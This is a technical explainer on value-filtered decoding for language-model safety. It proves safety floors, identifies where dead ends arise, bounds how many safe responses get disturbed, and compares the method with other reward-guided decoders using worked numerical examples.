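# Per-token value filters and the safety of whole responses: when the bound holds and when dead ends break it

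## Token filters, values and the two kinds of safety bound

A token filter removes some of a language model's options each time the model chooses the next token, a small piece of text. Developers use such filters to make answers safer without retraining the model. The filter applies to one token at a time, but it is the whole answer that can do harm, so the designer has to show that restricting single tokens also makes the whole answer safer. Engineers face the same problem when a controller blocks single movements of a robot, as do medical researchers when software warns against single treatments.

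### How a model produces a response

Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary size at roughly 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive probabilities that add up to one. The program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until it draws a special end-of-sequence token or the text reaches a length limit. Most deployed models work this way, as *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) explains, though some newer ones refine a whole block of text at once.

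The prefix, or state, is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far. The base model is the model without the safety filter, and it gives each possible next token a probability at every prefix. Here, the base model includes the operator's sampling settings, which change those probabilities. A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. Other settings remove tokens altogether. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) lists several, including top-k sampling, which keeps the k most probable tokens and gives the rest a probability of zero. These settings matter because a safety filter can choose only among the tokens they leave available.

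### Reward and value

The reward is the score of a finished response, usually 1 if the response is safe and 0 if it is not. A per-token filter has to act before the response is finished, when there is no reward yet.

The value of a prefix fills this gap. It is the expected reward if the base model continues from that prefix, and for a 0/1 reward it is the chance of a safe ending. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) bases its filter on this value. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) had already used it to make some tokens more likely and others less likely. Outside safety work, *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) uses the same idea for text that must obey a formal grammar. There, the "survival probability" of a prefix is the chance that the base model will complete it into a valid text.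 Practical grammar filters usually check only whether a valid completion exists.

One could measure the value of a prefix by having the base model finish the response from there a thousand times and counting the safe endings. Doing this for every candidate token at every position would be far too slow, so real systems train a classifier to predict the value, and its prediction is called the value estimate. For now, we assume that the exact values are known.

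The text so far can have a low value without containing anything harmful. For example, the word "Sure" is harmless, but when the prompt asks for something dangerous, a model that opens with "Sure" will often go on to provide it.

### A small example

Suppose a user sends a risky request and every response is two tokens long. The base model opens with "Sure" with probability 0.6, "Well" with probability 0.3 and "No" with probability 0.1. Two tokens can follow "Sure". One has probability 0.2 and ends the response safely, and the other has probability 0.8 and ends it unsafely. The value after "Sure" is therefore 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. After "Well", the safe second token has probability 0.6 and the unsafe one 0.4, so the value is 0.6. After "No", every ending is safe, so the value is 1.

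| First token | Base-model probability | Value after this token | Probability × value | Threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 | removes it |
| "Well" | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | keeps it |
| "No" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | keeps it |

The fourth column gives the chance of each route to a safe ending. The three chances add up to 0.40, which is the prompt's value, or the probability that the base model answers this request safely without a filter.

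The sum is also an average. It takes the values one token later and weights each by the probability of the token that leads there. The same holds at any prefix s where the response has not yet ended:

V(s) = Σₐ p(a | s) · V(s + a)

Here a runs over the vocabulary, p(a | s) is the base model's probability for token a, and s + a is the prefix with that token appended. Once the response has ended, V is the reward. The formula holds because every response that continues from s has exactly one next token, so we can group the responses by that token and average the groups' chances of a safe ending, each weighted by the probability of its token. Mudgal and colleagues cite the formula as a Bellman identity, a standard tool of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies sequences of decisions.

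Probability theorists call a quantity with this property a martingale. Given everything that has happened so far, its expected next value equals its present value, as with a gambler's money in a fair game. Single steps can be large even though the expected change is zero. In the example, the value starts at 0.40, moves to 0.2, 0.6 or 1 with the first token, and ends at 0 or 1 with the second.

The property carries over from single steps to whole responses, even though responses differ in length. In *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2026) treat the end of a response as a "stopping time" and point out that the length limit keeps it bounded. A classical theorem then guarantees that the expected value at the end equals the value at the start. Their martingale tracks a model's prediction errors, not safety, but the theorem also applies to values.

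All of this holds for the base model's own probabilities. A filter changes the probabilities, and then the average can move.

### What the filter does

The filter has one setting, a threshold c, and a token is admissible at a prefix if the value after that token is at least c. The admissible tokens to which the base model gives positive probability form the filtered support, and their total base-model probability is the accepted mass, Z. The filtered model samples only from the filtered support, dividing each base-model probability by Z so that the probabilities sum to one. Einbinder and colleagues prove that no other next-token distribution that avoids the inadmissible tokens is closer to the base model in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

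With c = 0.5, the filter removes "Sure". The accepted mass is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, so "Well" has probability 0.75 and "No" 0.25. The average value after the first token rises from 0.40 to 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.70. At the second position, after "Well", the filter removes the unsafe token, whose value is 0, and keeps the safe one, so the accepted mass is 0.6. After "No", it removes nothing.

The filter blocks every response that begins with "Sure", including the fifth of them that would have been safe. These make up 0.12 of the 0.40 probability of a safe response, so the filter blocks 30% of the responses that would have been safe without it.

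It also blocks them somewhat needlessly, because it could have let "Sure" through and still removed the unsafe second token. The value of 0.2 is for continuations by the *base model*, but the filtered model writes the rest of the response. Any proof about the filter has to account for this mismatch. The mismatch is harmless when the values are exact. As long as a token is always available, the filtered model's expected reward then never falls below c at any prefix it can reach. This guarantee is called a safety floor.

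The filter's behavior needs to be checked only at reachable prefixes, which are those the filtered model can produce with positive probability. At c = 0.5 the prefix "Sure" is not reachable, so it does not need to be checked.

A dead end is a reachable prefix at which the filter leaves no admissible token to sample. Z is then zero, and dividing by it is undefined. Dead ends can arise easily. Suppose the operator of the example model switches on top-k sampling with k = 2, which drops "No", and raises the threshold to 0.7. The remaining openings have values of 0.2 and 0.6, so no first token is admissible. The program then needs a fallback rule, such as refusing to answer or taking the token with the highest value despite the threshold. Einbinder and colleagues assume that Z is positive at every reachable prefix and call the assumption "mild" so long as c is not too large relative to the values.

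### Local rules and trajectory-level bounds

The threshold is a local rule that applies to one token at one prefix. A trajectory-level bound applies to finished responses, for example "at most 5% of responses to this prompt are unsafe". Filters enforce local rules, and whether a trajectory-level bound follows from them has to be proved.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) makes the same distinction in reinforcement learning, separating constraints that must hold at every step from limits on the probability of eventual failure. Its medical example has both a maximum for each dose and a limit on the patient's risk of death. Keeping every dose below the maximum does not guarantee that the risk of death stays within its limit.

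Something similar happens with the most obvious local rule for text, a cap on each token's own risk. Suppose that, whatever has come before, the next token has at most a 0.001 chance of being the one that makes the response unsafe. Over 1,000 tokens, the chance of an unsafe response can still be as high as 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. In general, a cap of ε on each of n tokens guarantees only that the total risk is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

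A simpler estimate, the union bound, adds up the risks. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to turn step-by-step guarantees for automated driving into a cumulative one, with a total risk that grows at most linearly with time. For the 1,000 tokens, the union bound is 100%, which rules nothing out. To hold the total risk to 1%, the per-token cap would have to be about one in 100,000.

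The 63% is probably not a realistic forecast. A well-known argument against language models has the same form. With a 1% error rate per token, only about 37% of 100-token answers would be fully correct. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that errors are neither independent nor evenly spread. They cite studies in which only 5% to 10% of tokens depend heavily on distant context, and argue that error rates on the remaining tokens shrink towards zero as context builds up. If only 90 of the 1,000 tokens carried the 0.001 risk and the others none, the total risk would be under 9%. However, the researchers built their model from other people's findings and have not fitted it to any benchmark.

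The objection matters less for a guarantee than it might seem, because the 63% figure doesn't assume independence. It is the worst case the cap allows, and it occurs if every token reaches the cap. A better bound requires proof that most tokens stay well below the cap.

Another approach is to accept that per-token allowances add up and to plan for their total. *Anchored Decoding* does this to keep a model from reciting copyrighted books. At each token, it limits how far the output distribution may diverge from that of a second model trained only on openly licensed text. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) prove that the per-token allowances sum to a budget for the whole sequence. If the allowance is the same at every token, it must be no larger than the budget divided by the maximum length, so doubling the maximum length halves the largest allowance per token.

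A threshold on value needs no such division. The value after a token already includes the risk from all the tokens still to come, so the same c works for ten tokens or ten thousand. The successive values are updated probabilities of a single event, the safe ending, so multiplying them would be a mistake. Applying a threshold of 0.5 at each of 1,000 tokens does not reduce the chance of a safe ending to 0.5¹⁰⁰⁰.

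In the 1,000-token case, suppose every token from the base model carries a risk of exactly 0.001. The model passes the cap at every step, yet 63% of its responses are unsafe. Its value at the prompt is 0.37, and a harmless first token barely changes that because 999 risky tokens remain. A value threshold of 0.5 therefore rejects every possible first token, which leaves a dead end. A safe prefix could pass only if 692 or fewer tokens remained.

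That is useful to know, but the user still has no answer. For every filter, whether it acts on words, robot movements or medical treatments, we therefore need to ask what it guarantees about the finished response and whether there is always a token left to sample.

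## Value-filtered decoding: why the bound holds with exact values

The filter in the small example is value-filtered decoding, which Einbinder and colleagues proposed in May 2026. They prove that it never lowers the chance of a safe ending and that it keeps this chance at or above the threshold c. They also prove an upper limit on the share of already safe responses that it disturbs. These results assume exact values. Under that assumption one can also prove, though the paper does not, that a dead end can occur only at the prompt and that, if the reward is 0 or 1, every finished response is safe, however low the threshold.

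### The smallest change to one token

Dividing by the accepted mass Z keeps the admissible tokens in the proportions they had in the base model. The justification is Proposition 3.1 of the paper, which measures the change by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new next-token distribution q and the base model's distribution p, this is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σₐ q(a) · log(q(a) / p(a))

with natural logarithms. It is zero if q and p are the same, and it grows as q puts more weight on tokens that p makes unlikely.

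Let f be the filtered distribution. For an admissible token, f(a) = p(a) / Z, so p(a) = Z · f(a). Now take any distribution q that gives no probability to inadmissible tokens, and substitute Z · f(a) for p(a) in the formula. The logarithm splits in two, and the result is

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ f) + log(1/Z)

The term log(1/Z) is the same for every q. The other term is never negative, and it is zero only if q equals f. The filtered distribution is therefore closer to the base model than any other distribution that obeys the threshold, and its distance is log(1/Z).

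In the running example with c = 0.5, Z is 0.4, so the filtered distribution's KL divergence from the original is log(2.5), or about 0.92. Choosing "Well" and "No" equally often would also meet the threshold, but the divergence would be 1.06. Always choosing "No" would raise it to 2.30.

The result depends on using KL divergence to measure distance. *Foundations of Top-k Decoding For Language Models* (Noarov, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) derives ordinary top-k sampling from a similar minimization, which uses KL divergence and adds a penalty for each token kept. Other distance measures lead to different distributions, some of which favor the most likely tokens more strongly. Top-k sampling keeps the base model's most probable tokens, whereas a value filter may keep only improbable ones. Z can then be close to zero, and even the smallest permitted change is large.

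### Filtering never lowers the value

Theorem 3.2 uses the base model's values, V, to give a lower bound on the expected reward of the filtered model, which writes the response. If W(s) is the filtered model's expected reward from prefix s, then W(s) ≥ V(s) at every reachable prefix.

The proof works backwards from finished responses. Einbinder and colleagues pad short responses with end-of-sequence tokens so that all responses are equally long. At full length, nothing remains to be written, so W and V both equal the reward. Now suppose the inequality holds for all reachable prefixes of some length, and take a reachable prefix s that is one token shorter.

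1. W(s) = Σₐ f(a | s) · W(s + a). The filtered model draws its next token from f and then continues as the filtered model.
2. This is at least Σₐ f(a | s) · V(s + a), because W(s + a) ≥ V(s + a) for the longer prefixes.
3. That sum is the average value of the admissible tokens, weighted by their base-model probabilities. It is at least Σₐ p(a | s) · V(s + a), the average over all tokens, because the filter has removed only the lowest values.
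4. The average over all tokens is V(s), by the formula for values.

The inequality therefore holds at s as well. Repeating the argument one token at a time carries it back to the prompt.

In the published proof, step 3 relies on V(s) ≥ c holding "by construction", since the filter has already checked every token in the prefix. This is true after the first token but can fail at the prompt, which the filter has not checked. In the running example, the prompt has a value of 0.40, below a threshold of 0.5.

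Fortunately, the step doesn't need this fact. Write A for the average value of the tokens that pass and B for the average value of those that fail. Then

V(s) = Z · A + (1 − Z) · B

A is at least c and B is below c, so A is larger than B. V(s) lies between them, or equals A if no token fails. A is therefore at least V(s), whether V(s) is above or below the threshold.

*Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (2026), a paper on robot learning, proves this step in a more general form. If a controller multiplies the probability of each action by a weight that never falls as the action's value rises, the average value cannot fall. This is because, of any two actions, the one with the higher value never has the lower weight, so values and weights cannot be negatively correlated. A filter is the special case in which the weights are 0 and 1, and the cutoff can be anywhere as long as it is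 the same for every action in that situation.

Reinforcement learning also has a known argument for going from one step to a whole sequence. Suppose that in every situation, letting a new policy make the next choice and the old policy make the rest is at least as good on average as using the old policy throughout. *Constrained Policy Improvement for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves that using the new policy throughout is then also at least as good as using the old one. *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* (2021) calls a result of this kind the policy improvement theorem. Theorem 3.2 applies it to a model that chooses tokens.

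### The safety floor

Every token that passes the filter leads to a prefix s with value V(s) ≥ c. By Theorem 3.2, the filtered model's expected reward from that prefix, W(s), is at least V(s). So W(s) ≥ c at every reachable prefix after the first token. This is the safety floor in Corollary 3.4.

The corollary's proof starts from a sampled token, so it doesn't cover the prompt, before any token is sampled. The floor still holds there if at least one first token is admissible, because the filtered model's expected reward at the prompt is an average of its expected rewards after the first token, each of which is at least c. In the running example with c = 0.5, the base model's value at the prompt is 0.40, but the filtered model's expected reward there is at least 0.70, the average value of the two first tokens that pass.

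The floor applies to each prompt separately, so it is stronger than a bound on the average over many prompts, which would allow the filter to do badly on a few of them.

The lower bound c still holds if an operator switches the filter off partway through a response, for example after token 50, and lets the base model finish alone. The value at that point is at least c, and value is by definition the expected reward when the base model continues. A filter that runs to the end removes more unsafe endings after token 50, which helps explain why c is such a weak bound for it.

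### Where a dead end can occur

The proofs above divide by Z, so Einbinder and colleagues assume that Z is positive at every reachable prefix. Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, make the same assumption for a broad class of methods that remove tokens, including top-k sampling. The assumption always holds for top-k sampling because the most probable token always stays. But a value filter compares every token's value with a fixed threshold, and the rule itself does not guarantee that any token will meet it.

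With exact values, however, the assumption can fail only at the prompt. Once the filtered model has written at least one token, the value of the unfinished prefix is at least c, because the last token passed the filter. That value is also the average of the values after each possible next token, weighted by base-model probabilities. If every token with positive probability led to a value below c, the average would be below c too, so at least one leads to a value of at least c, and the filter keeps it. The same argument applies after each later token until the response ends.

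This works only if the values belong to the model that does the sampling. Suppose c = 0.5 and three tokens can follow a prefix, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and values of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.80. The average value is 0.52, so the prefix passes, but only the third token is admissible. If the operator samples with top-k and k = 2, the third token is excluded and no admissible token remains. Values for the top-k model would have prevented this, because the average over the two remaining tokens is about 0.43 and the filter would have rejected the prefix one token earlier.

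Positive does not mean large. At c = 0.5, a prefix could have one possible next token with a probability of 0.001 and a value of 1, while all the others had values of about 0.4995. The prefix's value would be exactly 0.5, and Z would be 0.001. More generally, the tokens that pass have values of at most 1 and those that fail have values below c, so

Z ≥ (V(s) − c) / (1 − c)

A prefix with a value well above the threshold therefore leaves plenty of probability on admissible tokens. At V(s) = 0.8 and c = 0.5, Z is at least 0.6. For a prefix that has only just passed, the formula gives no useful minimum for Z. A program that finds an admissible token by drawing candidates from the base model needs 1/Z draws on average, or 1,000 in the extreme example.

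The prompt has not passed an earlier check. If its value is at least c, the averaging argument still applies and some first token must pass. If its value is below c, some first token may pass, but none is guaranteed to. In the running example with c = 0.5, two first tokens pass even though the prompt's value is 0.40.

A slightly different model has no admissible first token. Suppose it begins its response with "The" or "A", each with probability 0.5, and then writes one more token, which ends the response safely with probability 0.4 after either word. Both words have a value of 0.40, so neither is admissible at c = 0.5. The prompt is a dead end, although the base model answers it safely 40% of the time.

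At c = 0.4, both opening words pass, the same filter removes the unsafe second tokens, and every response is safe. The higher threshold fails because it requires evidence of safety at the first word, which in this example gives no information about how the response will end. The safe and unsafe endings separate only at the second token. If a model always opened its answer to some prompt with the same word, any threshold above the prompt's value would also create a dead end.

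The same is true on a larger scale for the thousand-token response described earlier, which had a value of 0.37 at the prompt. A threshold of 0.5 rejected every first token, but a threshold of 0.3 would remove only the tokens that make the response unsafe, which have a combined probability of 0.001 at each step. Every response would then be safe, and the filter would not change the responses that were already safe.

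An operator who knew the exact values could therefore avoid dead ends by never setting c above the prompt's value. A fallback rule also works. The program that Einbinder and colleagues describe draws a limited number of candidates and, if none passes, takes the one with the highest estimated value. If it instead had exact values for every token in the base model's support, the fallback would never lower the value, because the current value is an average of the values one token later and the highest of those is at least the average. Any token that passes the filter leads to a value of at least c. A prompt with a value of 0.40 would then never lead to a prefix with a value below 0.40, even if c was 0.5.

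Falling back on the base model's own probabilities gives a weaker guarantee. *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* uses this rule in its proof, leaving the original policy unchanged wherever no action passes. The average reward still cannot fall below the original policy's, but it is no longer guaranteed to be at least c. In a token filter, this fallback could also lead to a prefix that has no safe ending.

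### Every finished response is safe

The floor applies to the average over responses, so a floor of 0.5 alone allows half of them to be unsafe. If the filter also checks the last token, no response is unsafe.

A response ends with either the end-of-sequence token or the token that reaches the length limit. Nothing remains to be written after this token, so the value there is the reward, which is 0 or 1 if the reward is binary. Any threshold above zero rejects the 0 and accepts the 1, so the filtered model can finish only with a safe response. It always finishes, because it cannot reach a dead end after the first token.

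Hence, as long as the prompt is not a dead end, every finished response is safe whether c is 0.9, 0.5 or 0.01, so the threshold does not set the level of safety. In the running example, the base model answers safely 40% of the time, and the filtered model does so 100% of the time at every threshold above 0 and up to 1. The opening "No" is admissible even at c = 1.

The bound holds because an exact value contains so much information about how a response can end. A value of zero means that the base model has no chance of ending safely from that prefix. Even a filter with a very low threshold blocks every token that leads to such a prefix, so a safe ending always remains possible. Suppose the base model answers a dangerous request with harmful instructions that no later sentence can make safe. The value drops to zero at or before the token that makes the harm final, and the filter removes the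 token where the drop occurs.

*Attention Meets Reachability* proves the equivalent result for text that must obey a formal grammar. If a filter keeps only tokens after which the text can still become valid, and allows the model to stop only when the text is valid, every finished text is valid. The filter has to check only whether a valid ending exists, not how probable it is.

The last check is essential. If the filter in the running example checked only the first token at c = 0.5, the base model would choose the second token freely after "Well" and end unsafely 40% of the time. The overall chance of a safe response would be 0.70, which satisfies the floor but is far from certainty.

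"Safe" here means only that the reward is 1. In the experiments by Einbinder and colleagues, another language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, judges whether a response is safe. The researchers revised the judge's instructions until its labels better matched human judgment, and then agreed with its labels on 256 of 280 examples (91%). A filter with exact values for this reward would produce only responses that the judge labels safe, but some of them could still be harmful.

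Some rewards are graded, such as a score between 0 and 1 for how harmless a response is. The value is then the expected score, and both Theorem 3.2 and the argument about dead ends hold unchanged. The value after the last token is the response's score, so the filter accepts that token only if the score is at least c. At c = 0.7, no finished response scores below 0.7, so for graded rewards the threshold does set a level of safety for each response, not just for the average.

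Lowering c to escape a dead end also lowers the guaranteed score. Taking the token with the highest exact value still guarantees a minimum score. If the prompt's expected score is 0.6 and c is 0.7, every response scores at least 0.6 with this fallback.

### What the threshold controls

For a 0/1 reward, the threshold c mainly affects when the filter intervenes. If c is high, the filter removes tokens early, while many of the responses that begin with them could still turn out well. Lowering c delays removal until a safe ending has become unlikely.

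Suppose the base model writes a whole response while a monitor tracks its value. The filter would have interrupted the response where the value first fell below c, or allowed every token if it never did. The program by Einbinder and colleagues works in much the same way. It draws a token from the base model and draws more candidates only if the first fails, so it leaves uninterrupted responses unchanged.

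An interruption is unnecessary if the response would have ended safely without it. When the filter interrupts a response, the value is below c, so the base model's chance of ending safely from that point is also below c. Therefore, less than a fraction c of interrupted responses would have ended safely. At c = 0.25, more than three quarters of them would have ended unsafely.

Theorem 3.5 concerns a different fraction, the share of all safe responses that the filter interrupts. Let V₀ be the prompt's value. The bound for a single prompt is

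P(interrupted | safe) ≤ c / (1 − c) × (1 − V₀) / V₀

The bound follows from the previous limit. If safe responses make up less than a fraction c of the interrupted responses, their total probability is less than c / (1 − c) times that of the interrupted unsafe ones. The interrupted unsafe responses have a total probability of at most 1 − V₀, the probability of all unsafe responses. So the interrupted safe responses have a total probability of at most c / (1 − c) × (1 − V₀). Dividing by V₀, the probability of all safe responses, gives the bound.

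In the running example, V₀ is 0.40, so (1 − V₀) / V₀ is 1.5. At c = 0.25, the filter removes "Sure" and so disturbs 30% of the safe responses, as it did at c = 0.5. At c = 0.1, "Sure" passes, and the filter interrupts only responses that end unsafely.

| Threshold | First tokens kept | Safe responses disturbed | Bound from Theorem 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | "Sure", "Well", "No" | 0% | 17% |
| 0.25 | "Well", "No" | 30% | 50% |
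| 0.5 | "Well", "No" | 30% | 150% |
| 0.7 | "No" | 75% | 350% |

In every row, all of the filtered model's finished responses are safe. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.7 does not improve safety in this example, and it alters three-quarters of the responses that needed no change.

The formula reaches 100% when c equals the prompt's value V₀, so the bound is informative only for thresholds below V₀, where dead ends are also impossible. For a risky prompt with a value of 0.1, even a threshold of 0.1 is too high. The simpler limit is still informative there, because fewer than a fraction c of the interrupted responses would have been safe, whatever the prompt.

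Einbinder and colleagues prove the theorem with a tool from statistics. They compare the current odds of an unsafe ending with the odds at the prompt:

S = [(1 − V(s)) / V(s)] / [(1 − V₀) / V₀]

S starts at 1 and rises when an unsafe ending becomes more likely. In the example, the odds of an unsafe ending are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, at the prompt. After "Sure" they are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4, so S is 4/1.5, or about 2.67. S is about 0.44 after "Well" and 0 after "No". Among the responses that end safely, 30% open with "Sure", 45% with "Well" and 25% with "No", so the average of S over these responses is 0.80 + 0.20 + 0 = 1. For responses that end safely, S therefore stays at its starting value on average, like a gambler's money in a fair game.

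Ville's inequality limits how likely such a gambler is to ever multiply their money by a given factor. As *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains, the chance of ever doubling one's money in a sequence of fair bets is at most one half. A value below 0.25 corresponds to odds above 3, which means that S has more than doubled. So at most half of the safe responses can ever fall below the threshold, which is the 50% in the table.

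The published proof has a small gap. It assumes that the value always lies strictly between 0 and 1, but with a 0/1 reward the last token makes it exactly 0 or 1. For a safe response the final value is 1 and S ends at 0, so the average of S cannot stay at 1 until the end. The bound is unchanged, because S is still a supermartingale, a process whose expected next value is never above its current value, and *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) states Ville's inequality for supermartingales.

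The tightness of the bound depends on the size of the jumps in value. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), Ville's inequality is "quite tight" in practice, and statisticians often treat the overshoot past the limit as a minor effect. In the example the overshoot matters, because a single word takes the value from 0.40 to 0.20, well past the threshold of 0.25. With a threshold just above 0.20, the bound would be about 37.5%, much closer to the actual 30%.

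*E-valuator* (2025) applies the same kind of sequential test to AI agents. It tracks the scores a verifier gives to an agent's successive steps and raises an alarm when the run looks likely to fail, while limiting false alarms on runs that would have succeeded. A token filter also replaces the suspicious step.

For a population of prompts, Theorem 3.5 averages (1 − V₀) / V₀ over the prompts that produced safe responses. A prompt appears among these in proportion to its value V₀, which cancels the V₀ in the denominator and leaves the base model's overall unsafe rate divided by its overall safe rate. These two rates sum to 1, so operators can compute the bound from either one.

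Einbinder and colleagues report that the unfiltered model's responses were safe 84%, 76% and 86% of the time on three public collections of prompts, HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails. With exact values and a threshold of 0.5, the filter would disturb at most about 19%, 32% and 16% of the safe responses. At 0.25, the limits would be about 6%, 11% and 5%. With exact values, all finished responses would be safe at either threshold, except on dead-end prompts, so the lower threshold would be better. With learned values, the threshold also affects safety. One released classifier, the *value-steer safety value head (Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3)*, comes with instructions to use a threshold of about 0.3.

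### The smallest change to the whole response

The filter makes the smallest possible change at each token (Proposition 3.1), but not necessarily to the whole response. The KL divergence of whole responses is the expected sum of log(1/Z) over the response's tokens. In the running example with c = 0.5, the first token contributes 0.92. The filtered model chooses "Well" with probability 0.75, and the second token then contributes another 0.51. The total is 0.92 + 0.75 × 0.51, or about 1.30.

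A better solution exists. The proof of Proposition 3.1 also works with whole responses in place of tokens, so among all models that produce only safe responses, the closest to the base model is the one that discards the unsafe responses and keeps the safe ones in their original proportions. Its divergence from the base model is the logarithm of 1/0.40, or 0.92. It opens with "Sure" 30% of the time, "Well" 45% and "No" 25%. The filter with c = 0.5 never opens with "Sure". With c = 0.1, the filter opens with "Sure" 60% of the time, twice as often as the closest safe model, and then has to steer each of these responses to its unlikely safe ending. Its divergence is 1.12.

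A lower value threshold can move the filtered model further from the base model. *Attention Meets Reachability* gives an example in which only the texts "a" and "ba" are valid. The base model starts with "a" 60% of the time and then ends validly with probability 0.1. It starts with "b" 40% of the time and then ends validly with probability 0.01. A filter that keeps every token with some valid continuation writes "ba" 40% of the time, although "ba" makes up only about 6% of the base model's valid texts. This filter's KL divergence from the base model is 3.22 nats. A value threshold of 0.05 would exclude "ba" by removing the opening "b", and would reduce the divergence to 2.81 nats, close to the minimum of 2.75.

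These distortions can add up in long responses. For top-k sampling, Gareev and colleagues compared rescaling the probabilities at every token with rescaling them once across all responses. They proved that for some language models the KL divergence between the two results grows in proportion to the maximum length. However, in their experiments on Pythia, a family of open models, rescaling at every token produced text closer to human writing in most settings. The experiments did not involve safety, but they are a reason not to assume that the smallest change gives the best response.

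Exact values even allow a decoder to produce the closest safe model token by token. At each prefix, the decoder multiplies the base model's probability for each token by the value after that token, then divides by the value of the prefix. In the example, this turns 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into the required 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25. Tokens that lead to certain failure get a probability of zero, so no threshold is needed. The reason to use a threshold is therefore that real systems have only estimates of the values. An error in an estimate changes every reweighted probability, but it changes a filter's decision only if it moves a token across the threshold.

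## Reweighting tokens so that the average value meets the threshold

Multiplying each token's probability by its value gives the closest safe model, but most published decoders that reweight tokens multiply by an exponential of the value. The new distribution g is

g(a | s) = p(a | s) · exp(λ · V(s + a)) / Z_λ(s)

where Z_λ(s) is the sum of p(a | s) · exp(λ · V(s + a)) over all tokens, so that the probabilities add up to one. Einbinder and colleagues call this the Gibbs policy. At λ = 0 it is the base model. A larger λ moves probability from low-value tokens to high-value ones, but no finite λ brings any token's probability down to zero.

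The threshold c enters through the choice of λ. The hard filter requires a value of at least c from every token it samples. The softer rule requires it only of the average:

Σₐ g(a | s) · V(s + a) ≥ c

λ is zero at any prefix where the base model already meets this constraint. Otherwise, the decoder raises λ until the average equals c. Einbinder and colleagues prove that the resulting distribution is the closest to the base model in KL divergence among all distributions that meet the constraint. We call this method the average rule.

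In the running example with c = 0.5, the values after the first token average 0.40, so λ has to be positive. Solving for it gives about 1.21.

| First token | Value | Base model | Average rule | Hard filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0 |
| "Well" | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| "No" | 1 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

The decoder then applies the same rule to the second token. After "Sure", it has to raise the probability of the safe token from 0.2 to 0.5, which takes a λ of about 1.39. After "Well", the average is already 0.6, so λ is zero and the base model's probabilities don't change. After "No", every ending is safe. The share of responses that end safely is about 0.44 × 0.5 + 0.36 × 0.6 + 0.19 × 1, or 63%, compared with 40% for the base model and 100% for the hard filter.

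Much of the shortfall comes from responses that open with "Well". A perfectly safe second token is available after "Well", but the decoder still picks the unsafe one 40% of the time because the average value still meets the threshold. However, the average rule changes the model far less than the hard filter does. Its KL divergence over whole responses is about 0.16, compared with 1.30 for the hard filter.

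### How published decoders vary the rule

Controlled Decoding, the method of Mudgal and colleagues, uses one fixed λ at every prefix and sets no threshold, so it has no constraint to violate but also specifies no level of safety. With λ fixed at 1.21, about 70% of responses in the example end safely, more than under the average rule, but after "Sure" only 46% do.

*Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies the exponential to short segments of text. Its method, CARDS, draws a segment from the base model and always accepts it if its score reaches a threshold. A segment that falls short by d is accepted with probability exp(−d/β), where β sets the tolerance. If the segments were single tokens scored by their values, with a threshold of 0.5 and β = 0.1, CARDS would accept a draw of "Sure" about 5% of the time. As β approaches zero,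 this probability approaches zero and the rule becomes a hard threshold.

CARDS also raises its threshold as the response gets longer. The argument that a hard filter cannot reach a dead end after the first token would then fail, even with exact values and β near zero. A prefix with a value of 0.50 must have some next token with a value of at least 0.50, but it may have none that meets a raised threshold of 0.51.

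*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) scores each of the k most likely tokens by adding w times a reward to the model's output for that token, whereas the other methods multiply. One version picks the token with the highest score, and the other samples from a softmax of the scores. If the model's output is a log-probability and the softmax temperature is 1, the sampling version is the Gibbs policy restricted to those k tokens, with w in place of λ. The version that picks the highest score can switch tokens abruptly as w increases. With plain probabilities as the model's output and values as the reward, it would always open the example with "Sure" if w is below 0.625 and with "No" if w is above that.

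ARGS scores unfinished text with a reward model trained on complete responses. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) attributes poor guidance to this mismatch and trains a reward model on partial text instead.

The published method closest to the average rule is SITAlign, from *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025). At each token, it maximizes one score, such as helpfulness, and requires the expected values of other scores, such as harmlessness, to reach set thresholds. Solving for λ exactly at every token would be too slow, so SITAlign uses a quadratic approximation and meets the thresholds only approximately.

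SITAlign constrains an average, but the paper's motivating experiment arguably supports a stricter rule. A reward model scored responses from Zephyr-7B, a small open model, for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0, and GPT-4 judged over 90% of those scoring at least −12 to be harmless. That is a reason to want every response to score at least −12, but an average of −12 could come from equal numbers of responses at 0 and at −24.

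### The last step is enough for the bound

Einbinder and colleagues show in Proposition A.2 that if a model meets the average constraint at every step and every prefix, the expected reward of its whole responses is at least c.

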